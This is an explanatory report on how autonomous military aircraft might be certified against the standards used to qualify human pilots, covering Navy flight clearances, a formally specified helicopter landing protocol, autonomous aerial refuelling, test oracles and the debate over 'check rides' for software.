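# Certifying autonomous military aircraft against the standards set for human pilots

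## How military aviation approves aircraft and qualifies pilots

In military aviation certification, different people decide whether an aircraft may fly and who may fly it. Engineers examine the aircraft and find it airworthy if the evidence satisfies them that its design is safe to fly within stated limits. Instructors and examiners test the pilot, and a commanding officer then decides whether to trust that pilot with an aircraft, a crew and a mission.

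An autonomous aircraft upsets this arrangement because its software makes decisions that used to belong to the pilot, so whoever approves the aircraft is also approving the pilot. The US Air Force faces this problem with its collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), uncrewed aircraft meant to fight alongside crewed fighters. In *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots*, Costello (2020), a serving naval officer, compared how the US Navy approves aircraft with how it qualifies pilots. Costello interviewed people responsible for each process and reported that no approved way existed to certify a machine to make a qualified pilot's decisions. The main reason was that nobody had yet brought the officials a machine mature enough to need such certification.

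### Who finds an aircraft airworthy

Civil regulators, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States, oversee civil aircraft but mostly not military ones. Article 3 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that governs international civil aviation, and Article 2 of the European Union's basic aviation regulation both exclude military aircraft. Armed forces therefore certify their own aircraft (Capdevila Llompart, 2023, *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*). They also do so because military aircraft carry weapons, cross hostile territory and use airfields with little or no infrastructure, so each service has to weigh safety against the mission and decide for itself how much risk to accept.

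Military airworthiness rules vary because no international body standardises them as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for civil flying, and the common European military requirements are voluntary. According to Capdevila Llompart, manufacturers and authorities therefore negotiate a separate certification path for each programme, which can take months or years.

Each US military service oversees its own aircraft; there is no single military authority. In the Navy, Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR) is responsible, and as of 2020 the work fell to its engineering branch 4.0P at Patuxent River, Maryland. Before naval personnel operate a new airframe, weapon or software load, that branch must issue a flight clearance, which is formal permission to fly a given configuration within stated limits. In the Air Force, *USAF Airworthiness Bulletin AWB-006* (2011) introduced a template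 for a similar document, the "Military Flight Release", to replace three earlier kinds of release for experimental, restricted and special flights.

According to Costello, specialists called technical area experts each review the evidence in one field and approve one portion of a naval clearance. The Navy calls a piece of evidence an "artifact". An artifact can be anything from an expert's opinion to a full engineering analysis, and is often data on how a system performs. The process is meant to show an official what risk the Navy would be accepting.

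Early talks with NAVAIR about a large helicopter that would choose its own landing spot produced a list of eight reviewers. Two would review avionics, and one each would review software, safety, the flight controls, how the aircraft handles and how people work with it. The eighth was the "class desk", which has engineering responsibility for the aircraft type. None of the eight has the job of qualifying pilots, because the list came from a process for approving equipment. Any assessment of how well the aircraft does a pilot's job would have to fit into that process.

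### The British and German authorities

Britain has gone furthest towards a single regulator. The Military Aviation Authority's *About us* describes an independent organisation that regulates all air safety across defence and certifies new air systems and major changes to them. The government created it after the Royal Air Force lost a patrol aircraft in 2006 and Mr Justice Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the loss, the Nimrod Review, called for a radical overhaul of military airworthiness regulation.

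The British counterpart of the flight clearance is the Release To Service. Under the eighth issue of the Military Aviation Authority's *RA 1300*, it sets the configurations in which an aircraft may fly and the envelope within which crews may operate it, from peacetime training through to war. The Authority updated the rule to a ninth issue in November 2025. Uncrewed aircraft are not exempt as a class. In a proposed amendment, the Authority exempts only two categories of them, "Open" and "Specific S1", along with any aircraft that flies on a separate military permit.

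Germany keeps its armed forces closer to civil aviation law. Its Aviation Act requires certification for military and unmanned aircraft too, but allows the armed forces, the Bundeswehr, to deviate under their own regulations. According to the Bundeswehr's *Division 2*, licensed type inspectors, whose training generally takes four years, set the scope of the tests and use the safety level of civil aviation as a guide. They work in a division of the German Military Aviation Authority, which dates from 2015, according to EASA, the European Union's civil aviation safety agency. The authority has already certified a large drone, the Heron TP. Shephard Media's *German military aviation authority certifies Heron TP UAS* reported that it was the first unmanned aircraft in German service to comply fully with an internationally agreed airworthiness code. That code, which is NATO's, does not extend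 to the autonomous military aircraft considered in this report.

### How a Navy helicopter pilot becomes an aircraft commander

The Navy qualifies its pilots through a different chain of people, in what Costello calls a trust process. The helicopter aircraft commander is a good example because the steps to qualify are explicit. Most military helicopters have seats for two pilots, and the aircraft commander is the one who takes formal responsibility for the flight.

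After training in a squadron dedicated to a particular model, a new helicopter pilot joins a fleet squadron for about 36 months. The pilot's first goal there is to qualify as second pilot, which requires a current instrument rating, a set number of hours in the aircraft, and demonstrated skill in ground handling, navigation, night tactical flying and emergencies, including autorotation (descending without engine power). Examiners also question the pilot, orally or in writing, on subjects including weight and balance, search and rescue, and fleet tactics. Finally, the pilot undergoes an evaluation under NATOPS, the Navy's standard operating procedures for each aircraft type.

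The second pilot then works through the aircraft commander syllabus, which begins with simple navigation flights and builds up to complicated tactical ones. Some of the training concentrates on a single skill, such as landing in unprepared clearings, which accounts for 17 training events and 36 flight hours.

The Navy also requires at least 500 total flight hours, including 150 in rotary-wing aircraft, plus any hours in the particular model that the commanding officer sets. A superior officer can waive these minimums for a candidate of demonstrated ability if the unit's mission requires it. The candidate must also show the judgment to accomplish every task of the unit's mission, the ability to command and train a crew, and the leadership to run a detachment away from the home base.

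The oral board comes next. Costello observed three boards, for candidates from two squadrons, so this description does not cover the whole Navy. The squadron's second in command usually presided, joined by four or five department heads and one junior officer. The candidate was typically a lieutenant junior grade, well below nearly everyone else in the room. The Navy intended this difference in rank because it wants to see the candidate under stress. A board lasted about two hours.

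The junior officer asked for facts, such as the oil pressure limits at maximum continuous engine speed. Senior members described situations an aircraft commander might meet, often drawn from their own flying, then asked the candidate for a decision and listened to the reasoning. One squadron's commanding officer liked a scenario with no right answer, in which someone asks the pilot to fly a one-way mission with no guarantee of a safe recovery.

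If the senior member is satisfied, the board recommends the candidate to the commanding officer, who makes the decision. By this point the pilot has shown plenty of competence in planned conditions, so the decision depends on whether the commanding officer believes the pilot will cope when the plan fails. Jet pilots take another route, usually qualifying to lead a pair of aircraft within two and a half years of joining a squadron, but the commanding officer makes the same personal judgment at the end.

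These boards are a rough way to measure candidates. They differ between squadrons because missions differ, and squadron leadership changes about every 15 months, so two equally good candidates may face quite different questions. An engineer would not accept a test rig this inconsistent. But the officers are looking for something that no test rig measures, and they can usually base their view on many months of flying.

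### What the flight clearance leaves to the pilot

When NAVAIR clears an aircraft, its officials certify that a qualified pilot can safely carry out the mission in it. Engineers can test an aircraft to the edges of its envelope, but they cannot list every situation it will encounter. They do not have to, because the aircraft will have a pilot whose commanding officer has vouched for their ability to notice that something is wrong, work out what is happening and choose what to do.

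The engineers' finding depends on there being a pilot. Without one, somebody must show that the software can handle circumstances that nobody wrote down, and the process for approving equipment has no step for this. Under present rules, the pilot or the remote operator is responsible for the safety of the flight. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) warns that when a system acts physically without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to the designer, the developer and the tester.

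The squadron leaders Costello interviewed thought a programmer could get a helicopter to do simple tasks, but they doubted that it would perform like a qualified aircraft commander when things went wrong. They were glad that certifying such a helicopter was not their job.

The Navy has cleared uncrewed aircraft by keeping a person responsible and leaving the machine very few decisions. The MQ-8 Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, has an operator who programs parts of the mission beforehand. If the radio link fails, the helicopter flies to a preselected point and lands without evaluating the ground below. Developers similarly simplified the X-47, a jet-powered demonstrator that landed on an aircraft carrier in July 2013, by hard-coding every emergency procedure. A human could always override the computer. If the X-47 lost its link, it would fly a cleared approach to one of three airports or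 ditch in the ocean.

Costello uses such cases to separate automation from autonomy. An automated system carries out specific actions its designers gave it, such as holding an altitude, while an autonomous one can respond to situations they neither programmed nor anticipated. Nobody has a numerical standard for good judgment, but automation can be very capable and still be easy to certify against one. Naval jets, for example, can land on a moving carrier with the pilot's hands off the controls. To approve the landing system, officials need 95 percent confidence that the average touchdown point of the arresting hook lies within 15 feet of the ideal spot, which is halfway between the second and third of four wires set about 50 feet apart.

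NATO sets nearly the same limit. NATO's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Airworthiness Requirements (USAR)* (2019) is the text of STANAG 4671, a standardisation agreement among the allies. It adapts European civil rules for small aeroplanes to fixed-wing aircraft with nobody on board. Its scope excludes "non-deterministic flight", meaning flight where the profile is not set in advance or the crew cannot predict what the aircraft will do. The April 2019 edition, the latest in the standards catalogue, retains this exclusion. It also excludes the competence, training and licensing of the crew. The standard therefore contains neither the requirements for the crew's judgment nor those for software that would replace it. It leaves both to other forms of approval by each certifying authority.

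Australia's Defence Aviation Safety Authority (DASA) accepts the same standard. According to its *Certified Category UAS*, the standard covers automatic contingency behaviour programmed for the mission, because the resulting actions are predictable, but not actions that the remote pilot or air traffic control cannot foresee. An applicant with an aircraft that can act unpredictably must propose extra design requirements for DASA to approve, but only for unpredictable behaviour that could directly harm airworthiness. The guidance does not indicate what requirements would be sufficient.

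The word "non-deterministic" is slightly misleading here. To a programmer, a deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input. A neural network whose settings no longer change can meet that description, yet the crew might still be unable to predict what it will do next. NATO's wording makes the exclusion depend on the crew's ability to predict, so even a perfectly repeatable program could fall under it.

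### Autonomy, artificial intelligence and the two jobs of the software

The Department of Defense distinguishes "autonomy" from "artificial intelligence" (AI), though people often use the terms interchangeably. Autonomy means that people have delegated a task to a machine, which can carry it out without outside control. AI is one means of doing the task, and machine learning is a kind of AI in which the software's behaviour comes from training on data. An aircraft can be autonomous in the Department's sense while running entirely on complex hand-written rules, so the Department's definition is wider than Costello's.

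Testers judge an AI component mainly by measures of performance, such as how often an image classifier recognises a power line, but they judge an autonomous system by measures of effectiveness, such as whether a helicopter reaches a safe landing spot and delivers its cargo. A good classifier score does not show that the helicopter will be effective, because the classifier has to work with a particular airframe, its other sensors and the people around it.

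A second distinction, within the software, is between flight autonomy and mission autonomy. Flight autonomy holds the aircraft steady, on its path and within its speed and load limits. Mission autonomy decides how to carry out the mission. In a CCA flying beside a crewed fighter, flight autonomy would hold the formation, and mission autonomy would decide to leave it to investigate a radar contact. Flight autonomy roughly resembles the equipment that airworthiness engineers already know how to approve, while mission autonomy is more like the pilot whom a commanding officer would have to trust.

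Mission decisions and flight safety overlap. Choosing a landing spot is a mission decision, but a bad choice can destroy the aircraft within seconds. Most of what an aircraft commander's board asks about involves both.

### Two kinds of testing, and a guidebook

Military aircraft go through two kinds of flight test before entering service. Developmental testing checks whether a system meets its specification. Test pilot school graduates fly it under controlled conditions, against requirements that are clearly either met or not, such as Costello's example of reaching Mach 1.4 in a level acceleration at 10,000 feet. Operational testing checks whether the system does its job in realistic use. Experienced fleet aviators, typically with about seven years in the service, fly these tests, and a requirement might be that the system can work as part of a multi-aircraft strike on a distant, defended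 target.

An aircraft can pass the developmental tests and fail the operational ones. This matters more than usual for autonomy because a specification can only describe conditions that somebody thought of. Costello also wrote that the Defense Department requires only operational testing. That seems too strong because, according to the Department's guidebook, its instruction on testing directs the services to conduct both.

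The guidebook, dated September 2025, comes from the Pentagon office that oversees developmental testing. Its main readers are government test teams that work independently of the developer. It covers military systems that act physically in the world, from early simulation to service, but not the automation of tasks in aircraft that humans operate. It describes the problems of testing autonomous systems and recommends methods for each. One of these is task-based certification, or approving a machine for one task at a time, much as the Navy qualifies pilots.

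The guidebook is non-binding guidance. It assigns no organisational duties and is expected to be revised often as the technology changes. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, however, is binding for weapons that can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires senior officials to review and approve such a weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The Department of Defense also recommends the directive's testing principles for autonomous systems without weapons, but only as good practice. A programme that followed the whole guidebook would still have to persuade NAVAIR's engineers, or their counterparts in another service, to issue a flight clearance.

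## Turning a pilot's task into requirements that can be tested

Engineers can't test an aircraft against a requirement like "shows good judgment," because the aircraft could not fail it. Before they can assess software that replaces a pilot, somebody has to break the pilot's task into parts small enough to check. Costello attempted this for landing a large helicopter in an unprepared zone, one of the harder jobs in naval flying. An unprepared zone is a place other than an airfield or helipad, such as an open field beside a highway or a gap between buildings in a city. Over the previous 15 years, naval aviators' decisions in such landings had led to several fatal accidents.

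In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making* (2020), Costello and Xu turned the pilot's checklist first into a diagram, then into a table and a logical model, and finally into a protocol for programmers. They based the requirements on interviews with senior officers who qualify aircraft commanders.

### What the pilot checks

The crew of an H-60, the helicopter in Costello's example, begins with a briefing from a pocket checklist. They discuss the hazards they expect, the best heading and landing point, and any smoke or marker panels that will show the wind near the ground. They also agree on what would make them break off the approach, which way they would leave and how they would try again. The pilot will probably lose sight of some obstacles during the descent, so the crew chiefs watch for these and call them out.

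For the landing itself, the Navy teaches a procedure called SWEEP, which stands for size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power.

The pilot judges the size of the landing zone from about 200 feet above the ground, which includes deciding which objects in it matter. The rotor's downwash will blow a tumbleweed away, but a tall bush under the helicopter can tip it over. On a slope, one side of the landing gear touches first and becomes a pivot about which the helicopter can roll. An aeroplane landing at over 100 knots may tolerate a crosswind of 30 knots, but a helicopter's limit may be 5 to 10 knots. The wind also often shifts close to the ground in ways that are hard to anticipate from above.

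Elevation matters because engines lose performance with altitude. The escape route lets the helicopter leave if, for example, a vehicle or an animal enters the zone. Without one, crews abandon some low-priority missions because the extra risk is not justified. Lastly, the pilot compares the power available that day with the power needed to hover, both near the ground and higher up, where the helicopter loses the extra lift that the ground provides.

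### From checklist to state machine

Costello and Xu turned this procedure into a state machine, a diagram of the situations a system can be in and the events that move it from one to another. Their diagram has seven states, labelled A to G.

The helicopter starts at a reset point (state A), where its software checks whether it has more than "bingo" fuel, the amount it needs to reach a safe landing field. If not, the helicopter returns to base (G). Otherwise, the software picks a possible landing zone and runs the SWEEP checks (B). If the zone passes, the software plans a route to a hover point above it (C) that avoids obstacles and traffic and stays within the aircraft's fuel and performance limits. The helicopter repeats the checks as it flies the route (D) and as it descends from the hover to the ground (E), where it reaches the "safe on deck" state (F).

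If a check fails in state B or C, the software returns to state A to try another zone. If a check fails in state D or E, when the helicopter is already on its way in, the helicopter flies the escape route back to the reset point.

NATO's airworthiness standard excludes flight that the crew cannot predict, but Costello and Xu would allow the software to make unpredictable choices inside a "clearance envelope" whose edges are the SWEEP limits. At an edge, the helicopter would always abort and go to a predetermined point. An official would not need to predict the landing site, as long as they knew where the helicopter would not land.

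### Checking the specification for gaps

The next step was an operational procedure table, which sets the stages of the landing against nine conditions, from sufficient fuel to SWEEP remaining valid until touchdown. Each condition is unknown until the helicopter completes the relevant stage, then becomes 1 or 0. Costello and Xu used the table to check that the specification was consistent, meaning that no combination of values leads to two outcomes, which could tell the helicopter to land and abort at the same moment. They also checked that it was complete, meaning that every combination leads to some outcome, since a gap could leave the helicopter with no instruction.

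Every condition in the table rests on assumptions, for example that the fuel gauge works, that the programmers have entered the right wind limits, or that the software can tell a threatening object from a harmless one. All nine also depend on the sensors giving the software an adequate picture of its surroundings.

Costello and Xu then restated the requirements as ten propositions and entered them in the Prototype Verification System (PVS), a theorem prover, which is software that checks every step of a logical proof. Three propositions concern the ground: the zone is big enough, level enough and clear of obstructions. Five concern the conditions for landing, namely altitude, wind, power margin, a route in and a route out. The last two state that SWEEP can remain valid as far as the hover point, and from there to touchdown. Writing each proposition as *p*, the model amounts to:

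valid landing = *p*₁ ∧ *p*₂ ∧ … ∧ *p*₁₀

The symbol ∧ means "and", so a single false proposition rules out the landing. Under one lemma, for example, a zone is invalid if either its wind or its elevation is out of limits. Costello and Xu ran 11 hypothetical zones through the model. The model accepted only the first, which satisfied all ten propositions. Each of the others failed a different one.

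This result is modest, because a list joined by "and" is false whenever any item on it is false, even if the list contains the wrong items. PVS could not show that a helicopter can recognise a dangerous bush, because "clear of obstructions" is only a true-or-false input to the model. Costello and Xu say their analysis is not a formal verification, which would also require them to define and validate all the assumptions. The analysis does give officials a precise and repeatable statement of what the software must refuse to do.

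### Eight assessments and a football field

The protocol is a flowchart for the programmers who will write the landing software. It turns the first eight propositions into yes-or-no assessments that a zone must pass before the helicopter approaches it. The other two become checks that continue during the approach. Costello and Xu attached limits for an H-60, deliberately using only part of what the aircraft can do:

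| | Assessment | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size | A circle 75 feet across |
| 2 | Slope | Within 5 degrees fore and aft, and 2 degrees side to side |
| 3 | Obstruction | Nothing in the circle that would hinder a safe landing |
| 4 | Wind | Headwind of 2 to 20 knots and crosswind under 5 knots |
| 5 | Power | A margin of 10 percent throughout the approach and landing |
| 6 | Elevation | Below 3,000 feet above sea level |
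| 7 | Route in | A valid route from the start point to the hover point |
| 8 | Escape route | A valid route back to the reset point from along the way in |

Eight yes-or-no answers give 2⁸, or 256, possible outcomes, which Costello and Xu write as strings of ones and zeros. A zone that fails only on size scores 01111111, and the aircraft may land only if the zone scores 11111111.

Their example of a good zone is an empty American football field at sea level, with no stands or benches beside it. The goalposts obstruct both ends, so only the 70 yards between the 15-yard lines are usable. The field is 160 feet wide, so the centre of the 75-foot circle could lie anywhere in a rectangle of 135 by 85 feet. The clearance would cover every point in that rectangle, though nobody could say in advance which one the helicopter would choose.

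The example also specifies calm wind, but the protocol's Assessment 4 requires at least 2 knots of headwind. In still air, the field would therefore score 11101111 and the helicopter would leave to look for another zone. A pilot would hardly notice the discrepancy, but software would apply the 2-knot minimum as written.

With 8 knots of wind blowing straight down the field, the score becomes 11111111. The software plans its route, flies to the hover point and starts down. If someone then drives a truck onto the landing spot, the obstruction check fails, and the helicopter flies its escape route to the reset point, checks its fuel and starts again.

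Costello and Xu argue that a technical expert at NAVAIR would use a table of all 256 outcomes as evidence when accepting the risk, though they concede that the table may seem trivial. The table also shows how the protocol differs from a pilot. The protocol treats 255 outcomes as equally bad, so a crosswind one knot over the limit rules out a zone just as a building in the middle of it would. It also has no variable for the mission's importance, so it cannot accept a zone with no escape route for an urgent rescue, as a pilot might.

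Much of the pilot's judgment has ended up in the assumptions. For example, Assessment 3 depends on deciding what "would hinder a safe landing", the same problem of bushes and tumbleweeds that pilots learn to solve by experience. Costello and Xu showed the protocol to four naval commanders with the authority to qualify aircraft commanders. All four agreed that, if the assumptions were valid, the assessments would be enough to qualify the software for this task. That is a lot to assume, and the endorsement was not independent, because the same officers had helped to develop the requirements.

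The assumptions do fail in practice. Costello analysed flight tests in which an autonomous helicopter landed itself under controlled conditions but could not complete the task in conditions nobody had anticipated. Costello also used separate simulations to study how far sensors can degrade before their data is too poor for a sound decision.

### Refuelling behind a tanker

A second task came out of a two-day virtual summit on naval certification in June 2021, which Costello and Adams (2023) documented in *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems*. Officials from the Navy, Air Force, Army, NASA and the FAA met engineers from four aerospace companies and academics from three universities. They worked on a hypothetical aircraft so that rival companies could speak openly.

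The aircraft, with nobody on board or supervising it, must take fuel from a tanker. The tanker trails a hose that ends in a basket, called a drogue, and the receiving aircraft must push its probe into the drogue. Uncrewed aircraft had already shown that they could receive fuel this way with limited human help, in a 2006 study by NASA and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and in the Navy's X-47 programme in 2015. Both sets of flights took place under interim flight clearances, which require many precautions and are not meant for general fleet use. The summit's aim was to find a route to a permanent clearance.

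It divided the task into steps. The receiver uses satellite positioning to reach a point 5 to 20 feet behind the drogue. A camera and a neural network, software that has learned from examples, then locate the drogue and guide the probe into it. After contact, the receiver returns to satellite positioning and pushes the drogue forward about 10 feet to start the fuel flowing. When it has enough fuel, it backs out to its starting position.

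Throughout refueling, a keep-out zone surrounds the tanker, and a "corridor of autonomy" behind it is the only space in which the receiver may act on its own decisions. A separate monitor with fixed rules tracks both aircraft to make sure the receiver stays inside the corridor. The learned component is therefore needed only to find the drogue over the last few feet.

The corridor serves the same purpose as Costello and Xu's clearance envelope but is defined with fewer numbers. The summit settled what the corridor must contain, including the normal positions of the drogue and the refuelling point, but gave its size only as "some amount of room" for deviations, which is not yet precise enough for an engineer to test an aircraft against. The summit also left the military services to agree on criteria, standards and methods of compliance for learned components.

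Both specifications mostly limit the harm an aircraft can do. A helicopter that rejected every landing zone and returned home for fuel would comply with the landing protocol, and a receiver aircraft that never tried to engage the drogue could stay within its boundaries indefinitely. Tate, Grier and colleagues (2016) point out in *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* that, in theoretical computer science, any claim that a system is dependable can be broken down into safety claims, about what will not happen, and liveness claims, about what must eventually happen. The requirements need to cover both kinds, because a pilot who avoided danger but never completed a mission would not become an aircraft commander.

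### Scoring an outcome without knowing the best action

Tate and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses proposed a tool for this, the "normative oracle", as part of a scheme for licensing autonomous systems on accumulated evidence. In software testing, an oracle is any external standard for deciding whether a program has behaved correctly. A normative oracle applies this idea to the behaviour of a whole system and has three parts, which they compare to an answer key, a grader and a score. The answer key specifies desirable and undesirable behaviour, the grader is a method of comparing what the system did with the key, and the score expresses the result as either a pass or fail or a degree of compliance.

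For the landing task, the key might require the helicopter to touch down undamaged on ground within its limits and to accept most zones that meet them. The grader could compare the helicopter's recorded track with a survey of the site. The score might be the share of suitable zones in which it landed.

The most powerful oracles identify the ideal action in each situation, but an oracle that only evaluates results can still be useful. It is easy to see that getting stuck in rough terrain is a bad outcome, even though a good path through it may be difficult to choose. Such oracles are valuable for autonomy because designers often cannot say in advance what the aircraft should do.

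Scoring in hindsight gives a helicopter that lands safely on a poor site by luck the same mark as one that chose well. If a helicopter declines a landing zone, testers can't tell whether it was prudent or overcautious unless they have measured the zone themselves.

Testers also need independent measurements to catch the helicopter's own errors. Tate and colleagues describe a fault in the Boeing 787. The aircraft's developers took a test for misaligned packets of transponder data and built it into the software that corrected them. They set no new standard for how that software should behave and did not monitor it in testing, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long the system took to recover. Anyone testing the landing protocol could make a similar mistake by treating the helicopter's SWEEP results as the correct answers. If the helicopter measured a slope wrongly,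 the test would count that measurement as correct.

In a companion volume, Tate and colleagues divide oracles into three levels, using a driverless car as their example. Engineers check design details at the lowest level, such as the voltage on a circuit, and results that anyone would recognise at the highest, such as whether the car had an accident. The middle level concerns what "good driving" looks like. A car may hesitate too long at a green light or brake uncomfortably for its passengers even though every circuit works and nobody gets hurt. Tate and colleagues expect this level to be the hardest to define and the most useful as evidence, and it may depend partly on experts' subjective judgment. For a helicopter, the middle level might cover how late it abandons a bad approach or how many usable zones it passes over.

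### Too broad, too narrow or subjective

According to Tate and colleagues, current practice rarely produces requirements complete, unambiguous and testable enough to generate oracles from them automatically. In their example of an autonomous tractor-trailer, they pair each requirement with a metric where they can. "Arrives on time" becomes the predicted arrival time minus the actual one, and properly inflated tyres become a pressure of 50 to 60 pounds per square inch. "Stops at red lights" becomes stopping within *n* metres of the light, but they give no value for *n*. They list no metric for "follows local traffic laws" or "must identify suitable route". The tables are only partial illustrations, but the gaps are mostly in requirements where a human driver would use judgment.

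The Department of Defense describes two ways these requirements go wrong, using the example of a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything else. Engineers may specify the behaviour in so much detail that the autonomous system has nothing left to decide. They also tend to write contradictions, such as "the arm shall not contact objects" alongside "the arm shall grasp the tool". If they try to fix this by listing the objects to avoid, they will miss something that later turns up. Or they may delete every statement about behaviour as untestable and keep only a general goal, which gives the designer almost no guidance. People who write requirements for human operators rarely face this choice because they can rely on the operator to infer a great deal.

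The Department advises specifying what the system should achieve rather than how, asking for the minimum capability needed, and not assuming that a machine should work as people do. Costello and Xu's protocol follows this advice only in part, because its assessments come directly from a procedure written for pilots. Pilots check elevation largely because it affects engine power, and the protocol checks the power margin separately. A helicopter that could measure its power margin reliably might not need a fixed elevation ceiling of 3,000 feet. That ceiling would exclude every landing zone around Fallon, Nevada, where the Navy sends selected pilots to learn mountain flying.

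However, the Department's advice does not take into account that commanders would find a familiar procedure much easier to judge than a method that no pilot uses. Four commanders could read the protocol and compare it with what they expect of their own pilots.

### Which pilot sets the standard

Human performance standards, which the Department's guidebook recommends, could supply the missing numbers. These measures come from established training and proficiency standards. Testers would use the benchmarks people must meet to qualify, measurements of how well they do key tasks, and assessments of whether they can do those tasks in operational conditions. The autonomous system should meet or exceed this human baseline.

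The guidebook does not specify whose performance is the baseline. It could be the least capable pilot who qualifies, the average pilot or the best, and the choice can decide whether software passes. Suppose several aircraft commanders each judged 100 surveyed landing zones, of which 50 were unsafe. The weakest accepted four unsafe zones, the average pilot two and the best none. Software that accepted one would pass if the baseline were the weakest or average pilot, but fail if it were the best.

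The performance of the weakest qualified pilot is the easiest standard to defend under present rules, because a flight clearance covers any qualified pilot and the Navy therefore already accepts that risk. But a newly qualified aircraft commander is still learning, and serves under a commanding officer who knows that pilot's weaknesses and can assign missions accordingly. The formal minimum of flight hours can't define the standard either, because it measures experience, not performance.

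To use the average pilot as the standard, testers would need data on how a representative group of pilots perform, but a qualification board produces a recommendation, not a score that can be averaged. Requiring the machine to match the best pilot would give the most protection, but could exclude an aircraft that does the job as well as most people now doing it. It is also unclear who the best pilot is, since the one who reads the wind best may not handle emergencies best. For the checklist itself, Costello and Xu set a stricter standard than any of these by requiring the software to complete SWEEP accurately every time, which no pilot has to prove they can do.

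Each of these standards needs more than one number. If the software in the example accepted none of the unsafe zones but refused 20 of the 50 safe ones, it would match the best pilot on safety but might still be useless for a rescue. Whoever is responsible for the mission has to decide how many refusals of safe zones are acceptable to avoid one accident.

Some tasks do not need a human baseline. The Navy's touchdown limit for automatic carrier landings depends on the position of the wires on the deck, so engineers can check it without measuring a pilot's performance. No single distance can serve as the equivalent limit for landing in an unprepared zone.

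The Department acknowledges that human standards may not exist for a given task or may not suit a machine, and that measures made for people can be hard to adapt to new capabilities. It also warns that subjective standards require expert interpretation, which can make evaluations less consistent. As of September 2025, its tools for applying human standards were still in development.

The Navy requires an aircraft commander to show judgment, a standard with no numerical threshold. A test team could ask several commanding officers to score the software's decisions, since Tate and colleagues allow an oracle to consist entirely of expert opinion. Two officers might well score the same landing differently, so the team would have to decide before the test how much disagreement to accept.

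## What a passed test proves about a pilot and about a machine

If a pilot passed a set of test landings, a commanding officer would feel fairly sure about that pilot's next hundred, including landings in places unlike the test site. People who work on certification disagree about whether the officer can draw the same conclusion about software that flew the test equally well.

### The case for a check ride

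In *How To Demonstrate AI System's Safety*, an Aviation Week opinion piece from about 2020, Mark Roboff argued for testing machines the way pilots are tested. He then chaired an international committee on standards for AI in aviation, which had found no clear way to certify neural networks under existing engineering standards. Engineers cannot read a neural network and follow its logic as they can with ordinary code.

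Roboff pointed out that examiners cannot read a pilot's brain either, and would not know how to interpret recordings of its activity. Aviation instead relies on ground schools, a curriculum and the check ride, a flight in which an examiner watches a pilot work. For software, Roboff compared the ground school to the training data, which must represent the real world, and the check ride to the simulators and test procedures. Engineers can use the comparison to see what they need to establish, but they still have to work out how much data or testing is enough.

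*Driver's licenses for autonomous systems* (Pfotenhauer, Wentland and colleagues, 2026) suggests that familiar licensing routines, such as driving exams, may build public trust better than technical checklists do. This is plausible for the military too, because commanding officers know qualification boards far better than software audits.

However, a licence can build public trust without being evidence that a machine is safe. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2025) planned a publicised "driver's licence handover" for automated cars at a motor show in the city, and called the licence symbolic. The inspection company DEKRA was to test the cars beforehand so that the demonstration rides would be safe. Mcity, a test centre at the University of Michigan, has a more thorough exam, with roughly 50 competency tests followed by a second part made up of the most dangerous driving scenarios.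 According to an opinion article in The Hill, the competency tests exposed several deficiencies in commercial systems, which then needed software changes. Henry Liu, who proposed the exam, told Fortune (2024) that it would help developers meet less resistance from cities, and acknowledged that no test could prevent every crash.

Researchers have begun to try the idea in aviation. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) applies a regulated assessment framework, with people taking part, to software that directs air traffic. Language models have already taken written exams such as the US medical licensing exam and the bar exam, but a test of a physical control task, such as flying an aircraft, needs a setting that changes as the candidate acts.

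### What the examiner already knows about people

A check ride is short, but it works for pilots because examiners already know a great deal about people. They know that someone who can land in one field can usually land in a similar one, that skills fade without practice, and that a frightened or tired pilot makes certain kinds of mistake.

Specialists in educational testing say that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test that produced it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes two main threats to validity, drawing on the work of the psychologist Samuel Messick. A test may leave out part of the ability it is meant to measure, or the score may depend on something other than that ability. In the helicopter landing example, the check ride might include no dust, or the software might find the landing spot by a painted line that exists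 only at the test range. A human candidate could also use the painted line, but the examiner would probably notice and ask about it.

*Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) extends the objection by arguing that psychologists calibrate a human test on a defined population of people, and its scores may not mean the same thing outside that population. The paper mostly concerns language models that take intelligence tests and personality questionnaires, where the score stands for a trait that can't be observed directly. The criticism applies less to a check ride, which tests a sample of the job itself. Software that lands a helicopter during the check ride has shown that it can perform that landing, but it remains uncertain whether it will succeed the next time.

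Human licensing also leaves some qualities untested because everyone has them. *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2020) gives the example of a pilot's strong inclination towards self-preservation, which lets examiners assume that the pilot will not crash on purpose. Anyone replacing the pilot with software would have to list such assumptions and find a way to check each one. Tate and colleagues make a related point about driving licences, for which the evidence may include the applicant's age as well as a road test. Age is a rough guarantee of maturity in a person, but not in software, which does not mature simply by existing for 17 years.

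Experience also affects pilots and machines differently. Fortune (2015) reported an argument that a teenager who drives in good weather gets better at driving in bad weather, while a driverless car does not unless its manufacturer sends it new software. The article acknowledged that machine learning might change this, and it partly has. A developer can retrain a network on data collected from flights, but a network whose settings are fixed for certification does not improve during its first 500 hours of flight.

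Some specialists therefore reject the pilot as a model. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) concludes that, for the near term, AI should be treated as software rather than as an operator, because the standards for operators were designed around humans, a fault in AI can affect many systems at once, and engineers can test software in much greater depth than they can test a person. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety tells the civil aviation industry to "avoid personification" and to treat AI as a tool, partly because responsibility could become unclear if a machine held something like a pilot's licence. An authority could accept that principle and still use a check ride as a test, provided that a named person or organisation was responsible for the result.

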